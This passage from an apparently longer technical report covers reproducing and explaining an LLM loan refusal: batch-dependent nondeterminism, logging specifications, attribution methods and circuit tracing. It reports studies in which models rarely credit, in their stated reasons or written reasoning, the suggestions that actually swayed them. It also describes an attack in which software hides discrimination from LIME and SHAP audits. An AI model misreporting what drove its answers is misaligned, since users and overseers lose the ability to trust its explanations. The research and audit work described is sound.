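Engineers often try to make answers repeatable by setting the sampler's temperature to zero, so that it always takes the most probable token, or by fixing the seed for its random numbers. Both measures control only the sampler, and the probabilities it receives can differ between two runs on the same prompt.

The differences come from rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If we add the two 4s first and then add 1,000, we get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

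*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He published with the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows that repeated runs of a model can give different outputs because the batch changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server handles together to save time. The programs that carry out each operation on a graphics chip (GPU), called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The paper also shows that a common explanation, that the GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical bits every time.

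In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which each request needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the server has only one request, two processors split the sum and compute (a + b) + (c + d). If it has four, each processor computes whole sums, adding a, b, c and d in sequence. Both orders are correct, but rounding can make their results differ. The applicant's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the server, although no information passes between their requests.

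Horace He's team asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers that a model produced alone with answers it produced under load. Usually, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After that, almost nothing matched, because each new token depends on those before it. A decision stated in the first word of an answer is therefore likely to be more stable than one that follows a page of reasoning.

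Rounding can change conclusions as well as wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). If the bank's model gave almost equal probability to approving and refusing an applicant, the number of other customers online could be a but-for cause of her refusal.

Zhao and colleagues point out another weakness of a fixed seed. A request can move to another position in the batch while the server is processing it, and if random numbers are assigned by position, the request then receives different ones. Their system assigns the numbers to the request instead.

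### Making the server repeatable

He's team fixed the problem with batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the fix slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel.

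Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes of this kind, and vLLM's *batch invariance* page lists support for NVIDIA, AMD and some Intel chips. These modes can make generation much slower. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When they required a repeatable answer for one of the 11, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and throughput fell to 415 tokens per second.

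Their alternative is to generate every answer at normal speed, then recheck only those that must be repeatable. The check runs in blocks of fixed size and, if it fails, generation goes back to the last matching token. A bank could use this for loan decisions but not for its general chatbot. Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels but process each prompt separately. During generation, they add dummy requests to keep the batch size constant.

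The slowdown has shrunk quickly. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels as the load changes. By fixing the few values that control this choice, they kept the time per token to 1.04–1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67–10.3 times for the modes built into vLLM and SGLang. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a leading open-weight model, describes batch-invariant kernels with "minimal performance overhead". A supplier's argument that repeatable answers are too slow to offer is therefore weaker than it was in 2025.

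Besides batch size, servers can also vary in how they split long prompts into chunks and reuse stored results when two prompts begin with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) call a system deterministic only if the same model, deployment, prompt and sampler state always give bit-for-bit identical scores for every possible next token, however the server schedules the work. They tested two configurations each of the special modes in vLLM and SGLang. Three of the four passed every comparison on Llama3.1-8B, but on Gemma3-4B all four failed some comparisons in every category. Many such mismatches are too small to change a token, but a bank should test its own model before assuming from a setting's name that it makes output reproducible.

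To attribute an output, analysts often feed the recorded answer back into the model as part of the prompt, so that the model can process it all at once. Qin and colleagues compared the scores from this procedure with those from the original token-by-token generation. One SGLang configuration matched in only 3 of 384 cases on Llama3.1-8B, even though it passed all the tests on batch size. An analyst using it would be studying a slightly different computation from the one that produced the answer. Qin and colleagues' own engine, which comes with a machine-checked proof, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It runs on only one GPU, and the proof relies on assumptions about the compiler and the hardware.

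An operator can also record the load instead of removing its effect. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that an ordinary run can be recomputed bit for bit if the hardware and software are the same and the log includes the batch size, one integer for each pass through the model. Recomputation fails for the few kernels in which processors add numbers in the order they finish. Qin and colleagues' results suggest that the log should also include how the server split the prompt and what it reused.

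None of these approaches guarantees the same answer on a different type of GPU or with different kernel versions. When exact replay is impossible, an approximate check may still help. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method that reruns the model with the same seed and measures how far each recorded token is from the one the checker would have sampled. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B, the method detected every wrong configuration within a few thousand tokens, so a single refusal letter may be too short for a firm conclusion.

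### Mahale's traceability specification

In September 2026, Mahale published a specification of what a provider would have to record before anyone could attribute an agent's decision to one of its steps. It has four cumulative levels:

- L0 is what the AI Act will require, with logs as detailed as the provider chooses.
- L1 lets an investigator recover the sequence of steps behind a decision.
- L2 lets her change one step and rerun the rest with the original randomness.
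- L3 supports an attribution that can survive a challenge from an opponent.

Mahale thinks most monitoring tools already reach L1, and that L2 is the lowest level at which one can determine which component caused a decision. Twelve requirements, R1 to R12, define the levels above L0.

| Purpose | What to record or arrange | Level | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recover the sequence | R1: an identifier for the run and the order of its steps; R2: the type of each step | L1 | Cheap |
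| Preserve the content | R3: every step's inputs and outputs, or hashes of them with the content still retrievable | L1 | Grows with use |
| Fix the outcome | R4: the versioned rule that produced the decision, with no model call in it | L1 | Cheap |
| Repeat the randomness | R5: the key from which each random draw came | L2 | Free at design time, impossible to add later |
| Compare changed runs | R6: the probabilities at each draw | L2 | The most expensive |
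| Repeat the computation | R7: versions of the model, software and hardware, and whether the server is batch-invariant | L2 | Cheap |
| Replay tools safely | R8: whether each tool has side effects; R9: the outside data it read, and when | L2 | R8 cheap; R9 grows with use |
| Keep the evidence together | R10: logs kept as long as the documentation; R11: one company responsible for the whole record, or a shared identifier across companies | L3 | Policy, not engineering; R11 needs other companies |
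| Report effects fully | R12: the direction of each effect, and how often a derived figure was undefined | L3 | Cheap |

R1 to R4 establish what happened. An investigator who changes one step must know which steps came before it so she can hold them fixed, and she needs the original output to compare with the new one. R4 bars model calls from the final rule because a second model reading the letter to decide whether it was a refusal would add its own variation to every measurement.

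R5 is the requirement to adopt first. Many programs draw random numbers from one continuing sequence, so if a changed run draws one extra number, every later step receives a different one. The investigator then can't separate the effect of her change from the effect of the new random numbers. Under R5, the software calculates each random number from the run's identifier, the step's position and the repetition number, so later steps receive the same numbers in both runs. Saving the original numbers would be enough to repeat the run unchanged, but a changed run may need numbers that the original never drew.

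R6 is used for the same comparison. When a change shifts the probabilities slightly, two runs that reuse the same random number agree less often than they could. A better way of pairing them requires both sets of probabilities. Without R6, attribution is still possible, but some of its estimates are less precise. With R7, the investigator can tell whether a mismatch came from the bank's system or from the machines it ran on.

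R8 matters because replaying some steps would repeat actions that must not happen twice, such as sending the applicant a letter. Mahale requires the replay software to refuse such steps and to record the refusal. R9 prevents the investigator from rerunning the case against today's credit data and mistaking a difference caused by the newer data for an effect of the change she made.

No provider has yet tried to meet the specification, and Mahale's cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement. R7 requires a record of the model's identifier and the type of chip, but it does not require anyone to keep the model or the chip. So a log that follows R10 and is kept for ten years will probably outlast the hardware needed to replay it exactly.

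### Audit trails

Ojewale and colleagues instead designed their audit trail to show what an organisation changed, when, and who approved it. Small programs attached to the training, deployment and serving software record events, such as the end of a training run or a change to a prompt template, in a shared log. Staff add entries for approvals, exceptions to the usual controls and formal statements about matters such as data licences. Mahale's specification does not cover these human decisions.

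The design also makes tampering visible. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, the hashes from that point on no longer match. A company that controls the whole log could still recalculate the later hashes, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or registering the log with an outside timestamping service.

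The audit trail records too little about each answer for attribution. In the version that Ojewale and colleagues built, the serving software records the time taken, hashes of the request and the response, and optionally a short preview. The bank can use a hash to prove that a file it later produces is the original, but nobody can recover the file from the hash. The trail's basic format also has no field for random draws. A bank could sensibly combine the two designs by logging what Mahale lists and protecting that log from tampering in the way the audit trail does.

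### What the storage costs

The probabilities in R6 take up most of the space. For an answer of 500 tokens from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000, storing every probability in 2 bytes takes

500 × 100,000 × 2 bytes = 100 MB.

If the bank keeps only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, with 4 bytes to identify each token and 2 for its probability, it needs

500 × 20 × 6 bytes = 60 KB.

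For a million decisions a year, that is 60 GB instead of 100 TB. The shorter record loses little in most cases, since any token missing from it was no more probable than the twentieth on the list. The bank could also keep the full list at the one position where the model chose between "refuse" and "approve", which would add 200 KB per decision. The other items are small. Recording the batch size for each of the 500 tokens takes about 1 KB, and one description of the software and hardware can cover every decision made with them.

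Exact replay reduces the need for R6, because the analyst can recalculate the probabilities. Stored probabilities are most valuable after the supplier has withdrawn the model or changed its machines. They also let the analyst check how closely a replay on new hardware matches the original.

### Personal data and divided logs

A record that can reproduce a loan decision contains the applicant's finances, and the GDPR lets a company keep identifiable personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. Mahale acknowledges that keeping logs for ten years, to match the documentation, raises this problem but does not analyse it. Ojewale and colleagues advise companies to keep as little personal content as possible, prefer metadata to raw text, and redact. That advice conflicts with R3. If the bank deletes the postcode from the stored prompt, nobody can test whether the postcode mattered. Even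 replacing the applicant's name with a placeholder changes the input and possibly the answer.

Keeping different parts of the record for different lengths of time would ease the conflict. Software versions, prompt templates and policy documents contain nothing about the applicant, so the bank can keep them for ten years. It could keep her file, the answer and the probabilities under strict access controls for as long as she can bring a claim, and suspend deletion if she complains. The bank would have to justify that period. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs does not by itself justify keeping them for years.

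The bank has the application and the final decision, but if it uses a model over the internet, only the supplier knows the batch size, the kernel versions and perhaps the random draws. A credit bureau may hold the data that a tool returned. R11 therefore requires either one company that is responsible for the complete record, or a shared identifier in every company's log and a document stating who holds which part.

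Ojewale and colleagues propose connecting such logs without sharing their contents. Each company publishes a signed reference to its own entry, with a hash and a few non-confidential details, such as the model version. An auditor can then check that the entry she receives is the one the supplier originally made. The reference does not stop the supplier from deleting the entry after six months, so the bank should set a longer retention period in its contract before it makes the first decision. Mahale concludes that a provider cannot meet R10 and R11 through its own documentation, and that legislators would have to revisit the retention periods in the Act.

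## Attributing the output to the information the model was given

Once the bank can reproduce the refusal, it can test how changes to the file affect the model's answer. Input attribution scores each part of what the model received by how much it influenced the output. There are several procedures for computing these scores, and nearly all of them compare the model's answer to the real file with its answers to altered versions. The bank must therefore first decide whether to treat words, sentences, facts or whole documents as the parts. Facts suit a loan file best, because an applicant can dispute "two missed payments" but not the word "two" on its own.

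Suppose the model now applies the lending policy less rigidly and refuses the applicant with probability 0.8. The probability falls to 0.7 if the bank replaces one adverse fact with a harmless one, either a clean payment record or five years in her job, and to 0.1 if it replaces both. Let v(S) be the refusal probability when the file contains only the adverse facts in the set S. With A for arrears and E for short employment, v(∅) = 0.1, v(A) = v(E) = 0.7 and v(A, E) = 0.8.

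### Removing one fact at a time

The simplest procedure is leave-one-out ablation. Ablation means removing a part of the input or replacing it with something neutral, and the score of part i is the resulting fall in the refusal probability:

score(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

where N is the full set of parts. Each adverse fact scores 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. A file with n parts needs n + 1 runs of the model, provided that the supplier reveals the probability of each token and the decision is the first word of the answer. If the supplier returns only text, the bank has to estimate each probability by repetition. It then takes about 150 runs of each version before a difference between 0.8 and 0.7 is twice its standard error.

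Long documents have thousands of parts, so researchers have looked for faster ways to score them. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, score large blocks of text before the sentences inside them, and use a smaller model in place of the real one. Both shortcuts reduce accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, guarantee the accuracy of their estimates if the combined effects of many tokens fade quickly enough, a condition they call stability. They allow each token to be partly removed, and their algorithm estimates every leave-one-out score to within an error ε, using a number of runs proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. Beyond a certain length, a longer prompt needs no more runs. They proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor. The method needs gradients, so only someone with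 the model's parameters can use it, and they tested it only on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

### Sharing out the total

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. They average a fact's effect over every order in which the facts could enter the file. If the arrears enter first, they raise the refusal probability from 0.1 to 0.7, an effect of 0.6. If they enter second, they raise it from 0.7 to 0.8, an effect of 0.1. The average is 0.35, and the short employment gets the same. In general,

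φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of parts that leaves out i. The scores always add up to the difference between the real file and the harmless one, here 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

An exact calculation for n facts needs all 2ⁿ versions of the file, which is 4 for two facts and more than a million for 20. SHAP, the most common software for this purpose, usually estimates the values from a sample of combinations. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that SHAP still needs a lot of computation on long texts.

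Integrated gradients share out the same total by a different route. The analyst picks a baseline input b, moves from it to the real input x in small steps, and adds up how sensitive the output f is to each feature along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

This method needs access to the model's parameters, but the number of steps does not depend on the number of parts. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) used 20 steps.

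To apply the formula to the loan case, suppose that each adverse fact varies smoothly from 0 to 1 and that the refusal probability is 0.1 + 0.6a + 0.6e − 0.5ae, which matches all four known values. The sensitivity to arrears is then 0.6 − 0.5e. It falls from 0.6 at the harmless file to 0.1 at the real one, and its average along the path is 0.35, which is the Shapley value. The plain gradient uses only the sensitivity at the real file, so it equals the leave-one-out score of 0.1. In a language model, the path runs between the lists of numbers that represent tokens, so the points in the middle don't correspond to any text that someone could write.

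### Fitting a simple model to random deletions

LIME, introduced in 2016, treats the model as a black box. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), it creates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model that imitates the real one on similar inputs. The simple model's weights are the attribution scores.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted this idea to language models. They split the context into sources, normally sentences, and delete a random half or so of them. They then compute the probability p that the model would still produce its original answer, and repeat with other random selections. Finally they fit

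log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if source i stayed in and 0 if not. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which suits a linear model better than a probability because it has no upper or lower limit. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero. In the loan case, before LASSO shrinks it, each adverse fact gets a weight of 1.79, which means that it multiplies the odds of refusal by six on average.

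Cohen-Wang's team used between 32 and 256 deletions. For one answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) explain in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* that fewer deletions than sources can be enough because a model often relies on only a handful of sources for a given statement, and LASSO is good at finding a few large weights. The method would work less well for a decision that depended a little on each of 50 facts.

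ContextCite's scores are contributive, meaning they identify what caused the answer. The citations a chatbot adds to its text are usually corroborative, meaning the cited source supports the answer, whether or not the model relied on it.

### Searching for the smallest change

A counterfactual search produces an altered file instead of scores. The analyst looks for the version x′ closest to the real file x that reverses the decision:

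minimise d(x, x′) subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Finding the smallest change that reverses a decision requires only the model's decisions. Since the loan model samples its answers, the bank needs a threshold, and we can count a decision as reversed when the probability of refusal drops below 0.5. Replacing either adverse fact alone leaves that probability at 0.7, so the smallest change replaces both. For a file with 20 facts and one alternative value for each, checking every change to one or two facts requires testing 210 versions of the file.

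Programs such as DiCE search larger spaces by numerical optimisation. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rate DiCE highly for finding changes that flip the decision, but give it the lowest mark for stability because a second run may return a different change. The result also depends on the distance d and on which facts the analyst allows to vary. Nobody can say objectively whether clearing €300 of arrears is a smaller change than staying eight more months in a job.

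| Procedure | Access needed | Runs for n parts | Result in the loan case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Token probabilities, or many repeated answers | n + 1 | 0.1 for each fact |
| Shapley values | Same | 2ⁿ exactly; fewer with sampling | 0.35 for each fact |
| Integrated gradients | Model parameters | About 20 gradient steps | 0.35 for each fact, if the probability varies smoothly |
| ContextCite | Probability of the recorded answer | 32 to 256 | Each fact multiplies the odds of refusal by six |
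| Counterfactual search | Decisions only | n + n(n − 1)/2 for single changes and pairs | Replace both facts |

### Which result belongs in a notice of reasons

The scores of 0.1 and 0.35 are both correct. Leave-one-out measures the effect of changing one fact in this applicant's file while the other stays the same. The Shapley value measures a fact's share of the difference in output between her file and a harmless one.

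Confusing the two can mislead people in both directions. If the bank tells the applicant that her arrears account for 0.35, she may expect that clearing them would cut her risk of refusal from 0.8 to 0.45, when it would only fall to 0.7. A bank that looked only at leave-one-out scores might conclude that neither fact mattered much. Suppose that changing her postcode lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.65. Leave-one-out would then rank the postcode first, although the model refuses someone with the same postcode and neither adverse fact only one time in ten. (The bank should still investigate the postcode, because an effect of 0.15 could be evidence of discrimination.)

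Regulation B requires the principal reasons for a refusal, and Shapley values suit that purpose better because they don't overlook two facts when either alone would have been enough for a refusal. In a system that adds up points, the Shapley value of a factor is the applicant's points for it minus the comparison group's average, which is the calculation that the commentary on the regulation already recommends. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, by contrast, suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For that, the bank should report the results of the reruns directly. Fixing either problem alone would barely have helped, but fixing both would probably have got her the loan.

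### Different models with the same scores

Another model might refuse with probability 0.8 if both adverse facts are present and 0.1 otherwise. The arrears have no effect if they enter first and an effect of 0.7 if they enter second, so their Shapley value is again 0.35. Although the two models have identical Shapley values, an applicant who cleared her arrears would get a loan 90% of the time from this model but only 30% of the time from the bank's.

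*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind for every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would have had alone. No rule for reading such scores can guarantee better results than random guessing when a user has to decide, from the scores alone, between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the real input, such as whether a higher income would make refusal more or less likely.

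A model with one feature shows why. Completeness requires the score to equal the output at the real value minus the output at the baseline. If the model refuses with probability 0.8 at the applicant's income of €2,400 and 0.3 at a baseline of €4,000, her income scores 0.5. The score is the same whether an extra €100 would raise or lower her probability of refusal, because the calculation does not use the slope at €2,400.

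The theorem does not depend on the age or size of the model. It applies to classes of models whose output need not follow a straight line between the real input and the baseline, which include ordinary neural networks but not linear models. It is a worst-case result, so SHAP may still give useful answers about a particular model. But Bilodeau's team also found failures on average across eight standard datasets of tables and images. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) later reported a similar outcome after applying SHAP and integrated gradients to 116 features inside a language model and then altering those features. With a linear classifier, the scores modestly predicted the size of the effects (a correlation of 0.26) but not their direction (−0.05).

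Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define the question precisely and then query the model many times. This is often practical for a loan file. If the bank suspects that four facts influenced a refusal, it can run the model with all 16 combinations of them and publish the probability of refusal for each. Readers can calculate every leave-one-out score, Shapley value and smallest change for those facts from these probabilities, so nobody needs to choose a formula in advance. The approach is impractical when there are too many facts to test in every combination, as in a 200-page file.

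### Disagreement, baselines and manipulation

In interviews for Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they came across conflicting explanations in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would help data scientists, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so a court should not treat agreement as evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

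The methods sometimes disagree because they measure different quantities, as with 0.1 and 0.35. They can also disagree because they use different baselines. So far we have compared the applicant with someone who has neither problem. If the bank compares her with an applicant who has a clean payment record but the same short employment, the total to share out is only 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. All of it goes to the arrears, and the short employment scores zero because it doesn't differ between the two people. A company could therefore hide an awkward factor by choosing a baseline that shares it.

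Altered inputs can also be unlike anything the model saw in training. If the bank deletes the employment line, the model may refuse the application because it is incomplete. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats the validity of the changes as a separate condition of faithfulness. Scores must predict the effects of the chosen changes, and the changes must also be valid, which for masked text means that the model saw masked text during training. By this standard, methods that delete or mask text usually fail on validity. Gradient methods fail on prediction because people want to know about larger changes than a gradient describes. The bank can avoid much of the problem by substituting realistic values, such as "no missed payments", instead of deleting lines, but it still has to avoid absurd combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in the same job.

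Odd inputs also make fraud possible. Software that can recognise altered files can give fair results on them and discriminatory results on real files, and a method that learns only from altered files will miss the discrimination. Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated this attack on LIME and SHAP in 2020. They used small classifiers, but the attack doesn't require a small model. An auditor can make the attack harder by using realistic substitutions and choosing them without telling the provider.

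### Tests on current language models

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compared four methods on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 3 32B. In one test, they deleted random sets of passages and measured how well each method's scores predicted the ranking of the effects, where 1 is a perfect match. On Llama 3 8B, across three datasets, ContextCite scored 0.87 to 0.97 and AttriBoT 0.76 to 0.88. TokenShapley, which combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples, scored 0.12 to 0.39.

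However, the ranking of the methods depends on the test. ContextCite computes its weights from random deletions, so a test based on random deletions favours it. Trinh's team instead deleted only the passage each method ranked highest. In one comparison (Qwen 3 8B on HotpotQA), deleting AttriBoT's top passage reduced the log-probability of the answer about twice as much as deleting ContextCite's. A supplier who advertises a fidelity of 0.95 should therefore have to state which test was used.

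Their main experiment concerned facts the model already knows. They trained each model further on one collection of cybersecurity documents, then asked it 1,987 questions. Each question came with three passages from that collection and three from a collection the model had not seen. The extra training substantially changed how the scores ranked the passages. The rankings before and after overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The team also tried using the scores to identify which passages contained knowledge already stored in the parameters. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

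Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful. But a low score correctly shows that deleting the text made little difference, and the mistake is to read it as proof that the text was irrelevant. If the bank's model learned in training that lenders refuse people with arrears, deleting the policy from the prompt may change nothing, even though the policy supports the refusal. Either the policy or the training data is then enough for a refusal, just as either the arrears or the short employment was.

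Attribution is also harder when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Suppose the model writes "The missed payments breach the policy" and then "Refuse". If the analyst changes the payment record but leaves the written sentence in place, the model will probably still refuse because that sentence is still part of its input. The test can therefore miss the record's influence on the answer. Walker and Ewetz argue that most existing methods have this flaw because they measure only the direct effect of the prompt on each piece of the answer.

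Their method, CAGE, scores the influence of every earlier sentence on every later one, including sentences the model wrote. It discards negative scores and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path from the prompt to the decision and adds up the results. If A is the table of direct influences and I is the identity matrix, the total is A(I − A)⁻¹. Suppose the decision depends 0.8 on the sentence the model wrote and 0.2 directly on the employment line, and the model's sentence depends 0.9 on the arrears and 0.1 on the employment line. The arrears then get 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the employment line gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. A method that counted only direct influence would give the arrears a score of 0.

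Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, combining it with five existing scoring methods. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences first and measured how fast the original answer became improbable. CAGE improved the result in all 80 comparisons in their main tables, by 11% on average on two datasets and 16% on a third, which consisted of mathematics problems. However, it discards anything that counted against the output, so it would leave out a long savings history that made the refusal less likely. It also assumes that influence multiplies along a path. When the bank has enough computing power, it should let the model write its reasoning afresh for each altered file, which captures the indirect effects without either limitation.

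### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to measure how well ten explanation methods meet the AI Act's requirements. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability and the absence of irrelevant features, and weighted each property by how strongly they thought an article requires it. For Article 86, SHAP scores the maximum of 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for brevity, an average of 0.80. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, comes next with 0.68. By the same formula, DiCE scores 0.67 and LIME 0.40. SHAP also comes first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76).

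These figures look more precise than they are. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the three researchers revised every one using published studies, without running new experiments. They say the scores do not prove compliance. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is hard to reconcile with Bilodeau's theorem, or with the two loan models that share the same Shapley values. The researchers also assume that Article 86 requires an explanation of the model's behaviour, but on Mahale's narrower reading it does not. The ranking is a reasonable shortlist, but a bank should not cite 0.80 to a regulator as evidence.

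### The model's own stated reasons

Asking the model why it refused would take much less work. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such answers are true. They gave models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, together with a user's suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". The models had to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. To test whether the suggestion mattered, the researchers asked each question four more times without it. When a model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential if the model repeated that answer in at most one of the four reruns, and as not influential if it did so in at least three.

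Nine of the eleven frontier models credited an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases, including Claude Opus 5.5 (10%) and GPT-6.1-sol (17%). The other two models credited suggestions more often, including ones that had no influence. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of the influential suggestions and 65% of the rest, while GPT-5.5 credited 55% and 23%. Suggestions rarely influenced these models, so the percentages are based on only 126 to 396 influential cases per model.

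Zhou's team summarise this with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential cases that the model credits and the share of non-influential cases that it does not credit. Guessing scores 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. A bank that copied a model's stated reasons into a refusal letter would therefore have little idea whether they were true.

Earlier studies cited by Zhou and colleagues found that models also leave influential cues out of their written reasoning, so it is not a safe substitute either. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to catch such cases by comparing each written sentence with a trace of the model's internal computation. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets. The check requires access to the model's parameters, and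 it flags suspicious explanations without supplying the true ones.

### Training models to name what they used

Zhou and colleagues then tried to fix the problem through training. Their method, CREDIT, rewrites only the last line of each of the model's own answers. If the reruns showed that a suggestion influenced the answer, CREDIT changes the line to name the suggestion and state that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, it changes the line to "none". The model then trains on the corrected answers, which require no human labeling. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on questions it had not seen in training.

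| Approach | Balanced accuracy | Influential suggestions omitted | Other suggestions wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.49 | 100% | 1% |
| An instruction to name only what changed the answer | 0.51 | 96% | 3% |
| Training to admit the influence in the written reasoning | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| CREDIT's training with the labels shuffled | 0.50 | 78% | 22% |
| CREDIT | 0.86 | 14% | 14% |

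The shuffled labels rule out the possibility that the model merely learned to fill in the line. Most surprisingly, the model in the third row learned to report influence in its reasoning, with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but never did so in its final answer. CREDIT also raised the balanced accuracy of three other open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from 0.60–0.80 to 0.85–0.90.

Part of this success can be achieved with a simple rule that attributes an answer to the suggestion whenever the two match. The rule scores 0.76 to 0.89, because models seldom give the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced them. The harder test includes only answers that match the suggestion, so the rule does no better than chance. CREDIT's three main models scored 0.69 to 0.82 on this test.

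The results are weakest for the kind of information a bank would supply. Companies usually put their policies in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. For notes there, CREDIT barely changed Qwen3-8B's score (0.62 before training and 0.63 after). The trained model followed one neutrally worded note almost every time, but credited it in 2% of the cases where it influenced the output.

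CREDIT's labels also come from removing one item at a time, so they have the same weakness as leave-one-out. Without the arrears, the bank's model still refuses with probability 0.7. With four reruns, CREDIT would label the arrears "not influential" about 65% of the time and "influential" about 8% of the time. The same is true of the short employment. A model trained on such labels would often learn to write that it had relied on neither. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that detecting items that matter only jointly would require rerunning the model for each combination.

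The CREDIT paper treats rerunning the model as the reference standard. A single rerun without the suggestion matched the paper's four-run labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is slightly inflated because the single run was one of the four. But CREDIT gives the user an answer immediately and requires no access to the system. For high-stakes decisions, the paper recommends using the model's statement in addition to reruns.

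## Tracing the computation inside the model

An analyst cannot distinguish a loan system that stops once it finds the arrears from one that weighs both adverse facts by experimenting on the input. The analyst has to examine what the model computes between reading the file and producing the word "refuse". Researchers call this circuit tracing. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that the analyst claims carries out a behaviour.

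Most language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a set of weights called the attention pattern determines how much each token receives from each earlier one. The MLP transforms the information at each token separately, using thousands of small units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

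Many individual neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model's computation neuron by neuron. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers usually explained this by superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

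### Replacing neurons with features

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, for getting around this problem. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a probability of 65%.

To trace that answer, they first trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates the MLPs. It has far more units than the MLPs, called features, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any one token. Because so few are active, each tends to have a narrower meaning than a neuron. In the cross-layer version that the team used, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, the features a(l) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(l) are

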